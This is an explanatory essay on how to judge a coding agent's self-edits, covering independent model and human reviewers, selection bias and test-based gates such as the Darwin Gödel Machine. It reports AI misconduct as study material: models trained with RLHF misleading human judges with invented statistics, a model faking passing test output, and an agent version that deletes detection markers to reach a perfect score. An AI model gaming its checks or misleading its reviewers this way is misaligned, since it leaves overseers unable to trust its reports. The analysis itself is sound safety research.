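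In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 23 models in five coding agents to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Shape of Code counts 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs alone, compared with 6 expected under independence, and the counts for Python and Rust are almost the same. Nearly all of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused failures in all three languages.

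A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. So different models and tools can help a good deal even when their failures overlap. But an ambiguous instruction may mislead a reviewer the same way it misled the author.

A gate can hold a change back whenever any reviewer objects, rather than taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a similar rule at Swedish State Railways, which turned its signals red whenever two control programs disagreed. A bad change then gets through only if every reviewer misses it, but the gate also holds back more good changes. If two reviewers each object to 10% of good changes and their errors are independent, together they hold back 19%.

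### What a separate judge costs

The review itself doesn't take much money or effort. paddo says a second model is the easiest layer to add, because it takes one command. Zhuge and colleagues' agentic judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours on their benchmark, while the human experts needed 86.5 hours. A plain model judge cost almost as much, $29.63, but finished in 11 minutes.

Dealing with the findings takes more work. About a quarter of those in paddo's log were wrong, so paddo has Claude check every finding and discard the false ones. This saves work, but it also lets the model that wrote the code reject criticism of it. If Claude can't see a fault, it may dismiss the other model's correct report.

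An outside reviewer also lacks the project's history, just as a fresh copy does, and it becomes less independent the more the author explains.

The most serious drawback arises when the agent that wrote the change runs on the best model available, because a reviewer from another developer may then be weaker. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge long computer tasks. They recorded people carrying out pairs of similar instructions, then swapped the instructions to create plausible failures. Their measure averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored about 52%. Lù and colleagues had picked these tasks because three other models often misjudged them, and Haiku reached 87.7% on the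 easier ones. But an agent most needs a second opinion on hard cases, and a judge that is close to guessing offers little help with them, however independent it is.

A weaker outsider can still be useful as an extra reviewer. If a fresh copy misses 30% of bad edits and the outsider misses 50%, replacing the copy with the outsider lets more bad edits through. Using both would reduce the misses to 15% if their errors were unrelated, and to between 15% and 30% if they tended to miss the same edits.

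## People as judges and how their selection misleads

An AI reviewer, whichever company built it, has to work out from written instructions what the user already knows they want. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a sales page load faster, and the agent does this by showing yesterday's figures. A reviewing agent may well approve the change because the code is tidy and the tests pass, but a user who needs today's figures will reject it as soon as they see the page.

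People also don't share the weights of the model that wrote the change, so they have less reason to miss the faults it missed. But people who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Another advantage is that a person can be held accountable for the result. If a faulty change loses customers' money, the company can ask the engineer who approved it to explain, and a court can hold someone liable. Even Monperrus, who wants agents to review most changes, would keep human approval for code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

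Many reviewers say they are stricter when an AI wrote the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. For AI-written ones, 61.1% said they required more evidence. The share who would withhold approval if some doubt remained rose from 19.4% for human-written changes to 43.9% for AI-written ones, and the share who would pause the review because nobody clearly owned the change rose from 14.6% to 29.3%. With AI-written changes, they also put less trust in test coverage and more in working through the critical cases themselves. But these answers are self-reported, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI-written code may be warier of it than most.

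### Which changes people look at

Strict reviewers help only with the changes they read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who work with coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' code. People therefore have to choose which changes to read. Half of the developers said they required extra human review for high-risk changes. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex.

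Reading the large changes first is a sensible way to look for faults, but it gives a misleading picture of the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, most of them small:

| Changes | Number | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Large | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

A reviewer who reads only the large changes, and judges every one of them correctly, will estimate that 20% of the agent's changes are faulty, when the true rate is 5.6%. The reviewer will also miss 36 of the 56 faulty changes, because those 36 were small.

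In general, let s be the chance that a person reads a given change, and let f be 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it isn't. The share of faults among the changes the person reads is then too high by

covariance of s and f / average of s.

In the example, the bias is 0.0144 / 0.1, or 14.4 percentage points. Reading more changes doesn't reduce it if the person picks them in the same way, since 10,000 large changes would still suggest a fault rate of 20%. If every change has the same chance of selection, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

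Reading only large changes can also lead a person to throw away a good edit. Suppose the agent rewrites its own instructions, and the fault rate of its small changes falls from 4% to 2%. The overall rate falls from 5.6% to 3.8%, but the person sees no improvement in the large changes and may reject the new instructions.

A team can look for faults where they are most likely and still get a fair estimate. It could read every large change and a random tenth of the small ones, then count each fault among the small ones ten times. On average it would find 3.6 faulty small changes, count them as 36, and arrive at the right total of 56. The estimate would be rough, because the team would put the overall rate at 3% if it found one faulty small change and at 9% if it found seven. A large change in this example is five times as likely to be faulty as a small one, but if it takes more than five times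 as long to read, the team would find more faults per hour by reading small changes.

Review records from the code-hosting site GitHub suggest that people leave much of agents' work unread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other agents were the only reviewers of about 23%, and people took part in reviewing 15.9%. People probably read more than that, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

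In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by people, so the low figure doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues counted nearly all the rest as human review, but that category includes comments that say only "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

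### What people like in a change

A person who reads a change may approve it because it is long, polished or confidently presented. This bias can also affect models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model that imitates their ratings. If people overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training doesn't discourage it.

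In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better or only more convincing. They tested models with about seven billion weights, small for the time, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

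For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two rewards, one learned from human judgements of similar arguments and one from the public's ratings of chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to learn a reward for the programming task. A pilot study had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

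Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write their own tests and run the code. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
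|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings of chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row, people ended up with more wrong verdicts than if they had tossed a coin.

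The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selectively chosen passages, and they contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, but wrong programs often passed every test a student had written. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

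The models are now old and the time limits were tight. The programming result was also partly a product of the setup, because the reward imitated the way people test. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than RLHF training as such. A person who decides which edits an agent keeps is in a similar position to a rater, even if nobody trains the model's weights on the verdicts.

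Explanations can win people over without any such training. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics and science. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to check for themselves. Each of five groups of 25 saw the answers in a different form. The precision and recall they report imply these figures for what people accepted:

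| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The second column supports this only weakly. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of five or six points could easily be due to chance. The rise in acceptance of right answers is larger and somewhat better supported. Still, arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers, and an agent could write them with little effort. An agent's description of its own change is usually an argument for the change, and the person judging it could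 ask for an argument against.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, with two patches for each. Apart from correctness, the participants favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. These preferences are reasonable, but a patch that is easy to understand can still leave the flaw open.

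AI models had written all the patches. After each choice, the experimenters falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two patches, then let them choose again. Most ignored the label, but some switched to the patch with the human label, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

### Do people wave agents' changes through?

Monperrus thinks people approve agents' changes without reading them carefully because careful reading takes too much time and effort. Experiments don't support another possible reason, that people trust code more when an AI wrote it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was correct and whether its label named a person or an AI as the author. People accepted incorrect revisions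 more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

Other studies suggest that people put at least as much effort into reviewing AI-written code as human-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes and found that they gave code labelled as AI-written the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect more care, or just more faults to fix. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, however, reviewers who believed a patch was automated looked less at the code and more at the tests, which is risky if the agent also wrote the tests.

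Lack of time is a more likely cause of rubber-stamping, especially when the code is complex. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI, and concluded that human attention and judgement had become the bottleneck. A reviewer who has two hours a day for 40 changes can spend three minutes on each, the same time Wen and colleagues allowed for a single answer. So a reviewer can honestly report being stricter with AI-written changes and still approve many bad ones.

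### People and Claude Opus 5 on the same bugs

People's weaknesses as judges matter less if agents are worse. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. A "lights-off" factory runs without people, in this case with AI both writing and reviewing the code. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Half of the changes contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge, and the other half contain one that reviewers missed and somebody later reported and fixed.

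Agents reviewed each change and ranked their findings by severity. Nobody told them that there was a bug to find. Three models then voted on whether any of the top five findings described the known bug, and a check of 40 reviews by hand agreed closely with their votes. Claude Opus 5 did best, at a cost of about $3 and ten minutes per change:

| Reviewer | Bugs that people found before the merge | Bugs that people found after the merge | All |
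|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The 50% score for people comes from how Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs, not from a measurement. As they acknowledge, they put bugs that people had caught in one half and bugs that people had missed in the other. If 800 of the 1,000 bugs had come from the first group, people would have scored 80% and Claude Opus 5 about 77%. The even split has some basis, since they found about as many bugs of each kind when they searched the projects' histories. But they could not count bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

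The figures for each half are more informative because they don't depend on the mix. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed 20.4% of those they had caught. A team with only human or only agent reviewers would therefore gain a good deal by adding the other kind. The best overall result by an agent rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months.

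The benchmark provides little evidence about whether Opus 5 could decide by itself which changes to keep, because it measures recall on known bugs but not precision. Precision matters here because Opus 5 reported about six findings per change.

Agents' detection rates also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two very large private code bases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, which explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because finding the bugs requires knowledge that only the company's engineers have. The models may also have seen some of the open-source bugs and their fixes during training, but they could not have seen the private ones.

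Yang and colleagues also compared the kinds of bug that each reviewer catches. People were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at catching severe bugs. Selection alone could produce the second result. Somebody usually reports a severe bug that gets past the reviewers, so it can enter the benchmark, while a mild one may never annoy anyone enough to report it. The bugs that people are recorded as missing will then tend to be severe, even if reviewers miss mild and severe bugs equally often.

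A confident description can also mislead an agent. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both said what a condition should do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. The agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so they seldom tested such statements. Yang and colleagues would let agents work without people only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and would leave the final decision on important changes to "an accountable human".

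### Bugs that agents find and maintainers don't fix

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the broader task of searching whole projects for bugs. It collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents running on ten models then searched the projects' old versions, a few files at a time.

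The best run found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's findings matched one. Most of the other findings were real despite these low scores. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. People graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a conclusion. Paina and colleagues also estimate that an agent reporting exactly the bugs maintainers will fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26–47% today, because most of those fixes haven't been made yet.

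The agents found different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' repairs. Missing code for a type of input that the program should accept made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the maintainers' repairs. The bugs the maintainers fixed were also more likely to appear only in a particular environment, or only when someone looked at the output. Even among bugs of the same type, the findings of two GPT-5.6 Luna runs typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' repairs.

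Maintainers may know which bugs matter and rightly leave the rest alone, or they may fix whichever bugs they and their users happen to notice. When a program rejects a valid file, users see an error message and complain, but a wrong comparison can make a total slightly too low for years without anyone noticing.

Paina and colleagues favour the first reading. They argue that if maintainers had run out of time, the bugs they left would be of the same types as those they fixed, and the agents' findings suggest otherwise. This is evidence against lack of time as the only explanation, but it isn't evidence that maintainers had noticed the bugs, and Paina and colleagues concede that maintainers may not know about some of them. They could test whether maintainers had missed the bugs by mixing a random sample of the agents' confirmed findings with bugs the maintainers had already fixed, hiding which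 was which, and asking the maintainers which ones they would fix. If the maintainers picked the agents' bugs about as often as the others, they probably just hadn't noticed them.

### Do the reference bugs carry human selection?

In both benchmarks, every reference bug is one that a person noticed and thought worth fixing. This can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a program has 100 faults that cause visible errors and 100 silent ones, and people have found 50 of the visible faults and 10 of the silent ones. One agent finds 30 faults of each kind, and another finds 60 visible faults and no silent ones. If, within each kind, neither agent is more likely to find the faults people know about, the first will match 18 of the 60 known faults on average and the second will match 30. The benchmark would score them at 30% and 50%, although each found 60 real faults.

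A team that chose its reviewing agent by this score would get the one that notices what people notice. That might suit a team with no human reviewers, but a team with good ones would gain more from the first agent, which finds silent faults that those reviewers would probably miss.

The same selection makes it hard to say whether people or agents are the better judges. Agents tested on a list of bugs that people found look worse than they are, because the list leaves out bugs that agents can find but people overlook. A list of confirmed findings by agents would understate people's ability in the same way. Neither list includes the bugs that both people and agents missed.

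### A fair comparison

A fair trial would draw changes at random from everything an agent produced, including changes nobody had looked at. It would remove the author's name and argument from each change, and give people and agents the same instructions and the same access to the code. Each judge would then decide whether to keep each change.

People should judge the changes before they see what the agents found, because a person who starts from an agent's findings partly repeats the agent's selection. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of such an experiment with expert developers, the AI review drew the developers' attention to other parts of the code. They found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious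 ones, and they saved no time.

The trial would then have to check the verdicts against what happened later. A team that rejects a change never learns how it would have turned out, so the trial would have to keep some changes that the judges rejected. This is acceptable for low-risk work or in a copy of the system that no customer uses. The trial would also have to test every sampled change equally thoroughly, because bug reports alone would again depend on what people notice.

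None of the studies above does all of this. Wen and colleagues drew their questions at random and hid which model had written each answer, but they used exam-style problems. Yang and colleagues used real changes, but only ones in which somebody had already found a bug.

The trial would also have to be large. If 5.6% of changes are faulty, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 56 faulty ones. An estimate that a judge catches half of them would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Anthropic's main code base receives 1,000 changes in under an hour, but a person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours. Sampling large changes more often would reduce the reading, provided the trial recorded each change's chance of selection and corrected for it.

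## Running the changed copy and measuring what it does

Human and AI reviewers mostly predict what a change will do by reading it. The fourth position is that the system should judge a change by running a changed copy of the agent on some tasks, not by relying on such predictions. The search tool that showed one match at a time is a good argument for this, because it looked sensible but GPT-4 Turbo fixed fewer bugs with it.

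### From proofs to tests

This position grew out of a stricter one. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code and utility function, which assigns a number to how well it is doing. Its proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would raise the machine's expected utility. To keep a small improvement from shutting out a larger one, the proof must also show that the machine would not do better by continuing to search for another rewrite.

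Nobody knows how to write such a proof for an agent that runs on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool that seems obviously useful may not help, because its effect depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on. For example, a tool for running tests that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. They therefore replace the proof with an experiment.

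Measuring what a changed copy does gives up the certainty of a proof, but a proof shows only that a rewrite raises the value of the utility function as written. If the function leaves out something people care about, a proved improvement can still make that thing worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of versions of a coding agent. The first version has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The model's weights never change, only the code around it. In its main experiment, on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, each round goes as follows:

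1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few working children, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
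5. A working child attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two versions, it attempts another 140, which gives a more reliable score.
6. The child joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The system rejects only versions that no longer work, and it uses the scores to determine how often to build on each of the others.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. This 30-point gap is much too large to be luck. Even if each version had attempted only 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference (how far chance typically moves it) would be about 8 points. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

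The new versions could view part of a file and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, but test scores still determined how often the system built on each version.

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to test which parts of the method mattered. When the first version of the agent wrote all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents also write better edits. When the system always built on the latest working version instead of choosing from the archive, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best version had scored below their own parents. Those lower scores may have been due to chance, but a rule requiring an immediate gain would have eliminated both ancestors. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* likewise credits some weak ancestors with ideas that led to large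 gains in their descendants.

The edits also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first version solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%.

### Other ways to use the scores

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns and colleagues developed at about the same time, the best version so far always writes the next one. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, it improved very little. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the steps the agent added interrupted the reasoning of a model that already reasoned well.

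Their formula for the best version is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds),

and they halve U if the agent runs out of time. A version that gave up on every task at once, at no cost, would get 0.5. A version that solved every task but used nearly all the money and time would get barely more. The agent didn't exploit this, but the example shows that relying on measurement doesn't remove human judgement. Somebody still had to decide that saving $2 per task was worth as much as solving another 10% of the tasks.

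Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question whether a version's own score is the right thing to measure, because if the agent will keep changing itself, a version matters mainly for what its descendants can do. They found that the score used to guide the search correlated only weakly with the performance of a version's best descendant. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

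The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of a version and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

estimated potential = tests passed in the clade / tests attempted in the clade.

Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tests, but its three children pass only 15 of 60 each. Version B passes 24, and its three children pass 33 each. A has the better score, but its clade has passed only 75 of 240 tests (31%), while B's has passed 123 (51%). The system would therefore be more likely to build on B. It also assigns tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing.

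The pooled estimate correlated with the best descendant's performance at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures are weighted toward versions with more test results. Without that weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, a much smaller lead over the two older systems, which have correlations of 0.41 and 0.44.

It is less clear whether this produces better agents. With up to 800 tests each, drawn from 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50.0%, but it ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. These scores are 34, 32 and 30 of the 60 tasks, so chance could easily account for the order. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less computing time is more convincing. It took 517 processor hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 compared with 2,385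 on Polyglot.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns the test logs into an instruction about what to improve. That works for coding because an agent that codes better is also better at editing itself, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not edit itself any better. A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program, and lets the agent rewrite both.

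Their system gained about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed it specifically for coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, and those gains held on tasks not used in the search. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance to itself. When the researchers moved the resulting agents to grading mathematics solutions, the agents were still good at producing improved versions, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that proposes improvements. In the main experiments, however, the agent could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

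### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

A score on 60 tasks depends partly on luck, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some tasks are also much harder than others. Having the old and new versions attempt the same tasks prevents either from getting an easier set, but it doesn't remove the variation between attempts.

The household agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (November 2026) edits its own weights and compares each edited copy with the previous night's version. Both versions get the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. The testing software reports the average difference between the two versions with its standard error, and labels any difference within two standard errors of zero as noise.

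The agent had been wasting many of its steps on replies that reached the length limit before it chose an action. On the second of four nights, it ran 13 paired tests of edits meant to fix this, and five clearly favoured the edit. It then asked for its one confirmation test, on 256 practice tasks that it could not use in its earlier tests. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. The share of tasks completed rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1, which is just within the range of noise. The rule required only a clear fall in wasted steps and no clear fall in completed tasks, so the agent kept the edit.

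A much larger test on tasks from outside the nightly practice set later showed that the share of tasks completed had also risen, from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 1.9 to 5.2 points. On the fourth night, the agent's own tests seemed to show more completed tasks, but the confirmation showed no gain and the agent withdrew the edit. A smaller model from the same family never requested a test, and its edit failed the confirmation.

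The agent makes the final decision, so this is still a form of self-review. But it can't alter the numbers it bases that decision on or practise on the tasks used for confirmation.

The arithmetic behind a paired test is simple. Suppose the old version of an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the new version passes 66:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 52 | 8 |
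| Old version fails | 14 | 26 |

Only the 22 tasks on which the versions differ help to tell them apart. The new version gained 14 and lost 8, a net gain of 6. The standard error of that gain is

√(14 + 8 − 6²/100) = √21.64 ≈ 4.65.

The gain is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors, and a gate that requires two would not accept the edit yet. If the edit had no effect and each of the 22 tasks was equally likely to go either way, the new version would still gain 14 or more of them about one time in seven. The result fits a true gain of anywhere from −3 to 15 tasks, so the edit may well be good, but the team needs more tasks to find out.

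If the versions kept differing at the same rate, a gain of six percentage points would reach two standard errors at about 240 tasks. But with 240 tasks, an edit truly worth six points would reach that threshold only about half the time, because the measured gain would fall below six points by chance in the other half. With about 540 tasks, it would pass roughly five times in six. Pairing still helps a good deal, since the standard error would have been about 6.8 points if each version had attempted its own random set of 100 tasks.

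Small gains take many trials to confirm. In the household agent's large test, 15.5% of the paired attempts went from failure to success and 11.9% went from success to failure. It takes over 800 independent pairs for a difference that small to reach two standard errors.

### What the tests leave out

A coding benchmark usually checks whether the agent's code works, but it may not check whether the agent asked before deleting a file or whether anyone can maintain the code. If the agent learns to stop asking, it may finish more tasks and score higher. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, acknowledge that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, each generation of self-modification could make the agent worse in those respects.

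They reply that a team can add the missing properties to the tests. This works for any property that somebody has thought of and can measure. But a reviewer, human or AI, can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for. That is a good reason to let a reviewer block an edit that has passed its tests, but it doesn't justify letting a reviewer approve an edit that has failed them.

### Benchmarks that wear out

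A benchmark becomes less useful when agents pass nearly all its tasks. If the old version passes 97 of 100 tasks, a new version that passes all 100 gains only 3, with a standard error of about 1.7. That gain is less than two standard errors, so no edit could pass the gate. The benchmark's tasks may also have been in the model's training data, so Wang and colleagues tested their best agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has newer tasks. It scored 27.0%, compared with a previous best of 24.7%.

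Reusing the same tasks to choose between many edits also makes it more likely that a useless edit will pass by chance. A useless edit has about a 2.3% chance of appearing to improve the score by more than two standard errors. If an agent tries 80 useless edits and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to improve the score by that much is about 84%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores may show this effect. Its best version scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first version, which nobody had selected for its score, scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark.

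*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues more generally that a gain on the test tasks is not enough to show that a self-editing agent has improved, unless the range of edits it can make stays limited relative to the amount of test data. The agent's own edits can widen that range.

Fresh tasks are the obvious remedy, although an agent that writes its own may choose ones it can already do. Another remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of edits grows. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a fixed limit on the agent's total risk of error over its whole life. For example, a team could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first edit, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous chance for each later edit. These chances never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement is at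 most 5%.

As a result, the agent rejects more good edits. With this budget, the tenth edit would need a gain of about 3.9 standard errors to be accepted. A budget that shrinks more slowly would be less strict, and more test tasks would make real gains easier to detect. The guarantee holds only if each test is valid, and it covers only the objective that the team chose to measure.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

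The Darwin Gödel Machine also provides a clear case of an agent gaming its measure. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes faked tool use when its context became very long. It wrote a command to run tests, followed by invented results in which every test passed. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to eliminate this fault.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three tasks, and its score was the average across them, with a maximum of 2 points. The system hid the scoring functions from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

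One version scored 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers. The scoring functions then had nothing to detect, though the model could still invent results. A gate based only on the score would have ranked this version above the first.

The agent gamed the score less often when it couldn't see the scoring functions. But the markers came from code that the agent was free to edit, so the measurement was not fully external. Recording tool calls in software that the agent can't change would have stopped this trick, but it can't stop an agent from finding behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason. Someone still needs to look at how the best versions got their scores, especially when a score jumps to perfect after two edits.

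### When the change affects the test

Before today's coding agents existed, one participant in an online discussion of self-modifying AI thought that a formal proof before each change was unnecessary. The participant suggested that a careful AI could make a copy of itself with the modification, try the copy on a set of problems and undo any change that made it worse. The participant accepted that this could fail badly if a change drastically altered the AI's behaviour, but expected that most mistakes would only make the AI less competent and that it would notice them.

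Another participant asked whether this would also work for changes to how the AI makes or evaluates its modifications. They gave the example of Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to notice the problem and restart it. A third worried that each change might look worthwhile even though routinely accepting such changes would eventually lead to disaster. If every change carries a 1% risk of a serious error that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such error in 100 changes is about 63%.

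The first participant's method is now standard practice, and it works well for changes to tools and prompts. The doubt about evaluation is harder to answer. If an agent edits its testing procedure to count tasks that run out of time as passed, its scores rise at once, and the new procedure can't reveal the mistake because the mistake is in the procedure itself. Scores from before and after the edit also can't be compared, as happens when a developer replaces the evaluator during a run.

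According to *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, the Gödel machine could even make a rewrite that destroyed its own proof searcher, provided it had first proved that doing so was best. Tests on a sample of tasks can't prove that a change is best, and the systems described here mostly avoid this problem by not letting the agent change its evaluation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should be able to change its evaluation too, but have gone only as far as preliminary experiments in which the agent improves the rule for choosing parents.

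A team that wants to let an agent improve its tests could try each new testing procedure on a collection of old versions of the agent whose quality the team already knows, including some the team has broken on purpose. If the new procedure gives the broken versions good scores, the team should reject it. The agent must not be able to edit that collection.

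## Whether a fresh session removes the leniency

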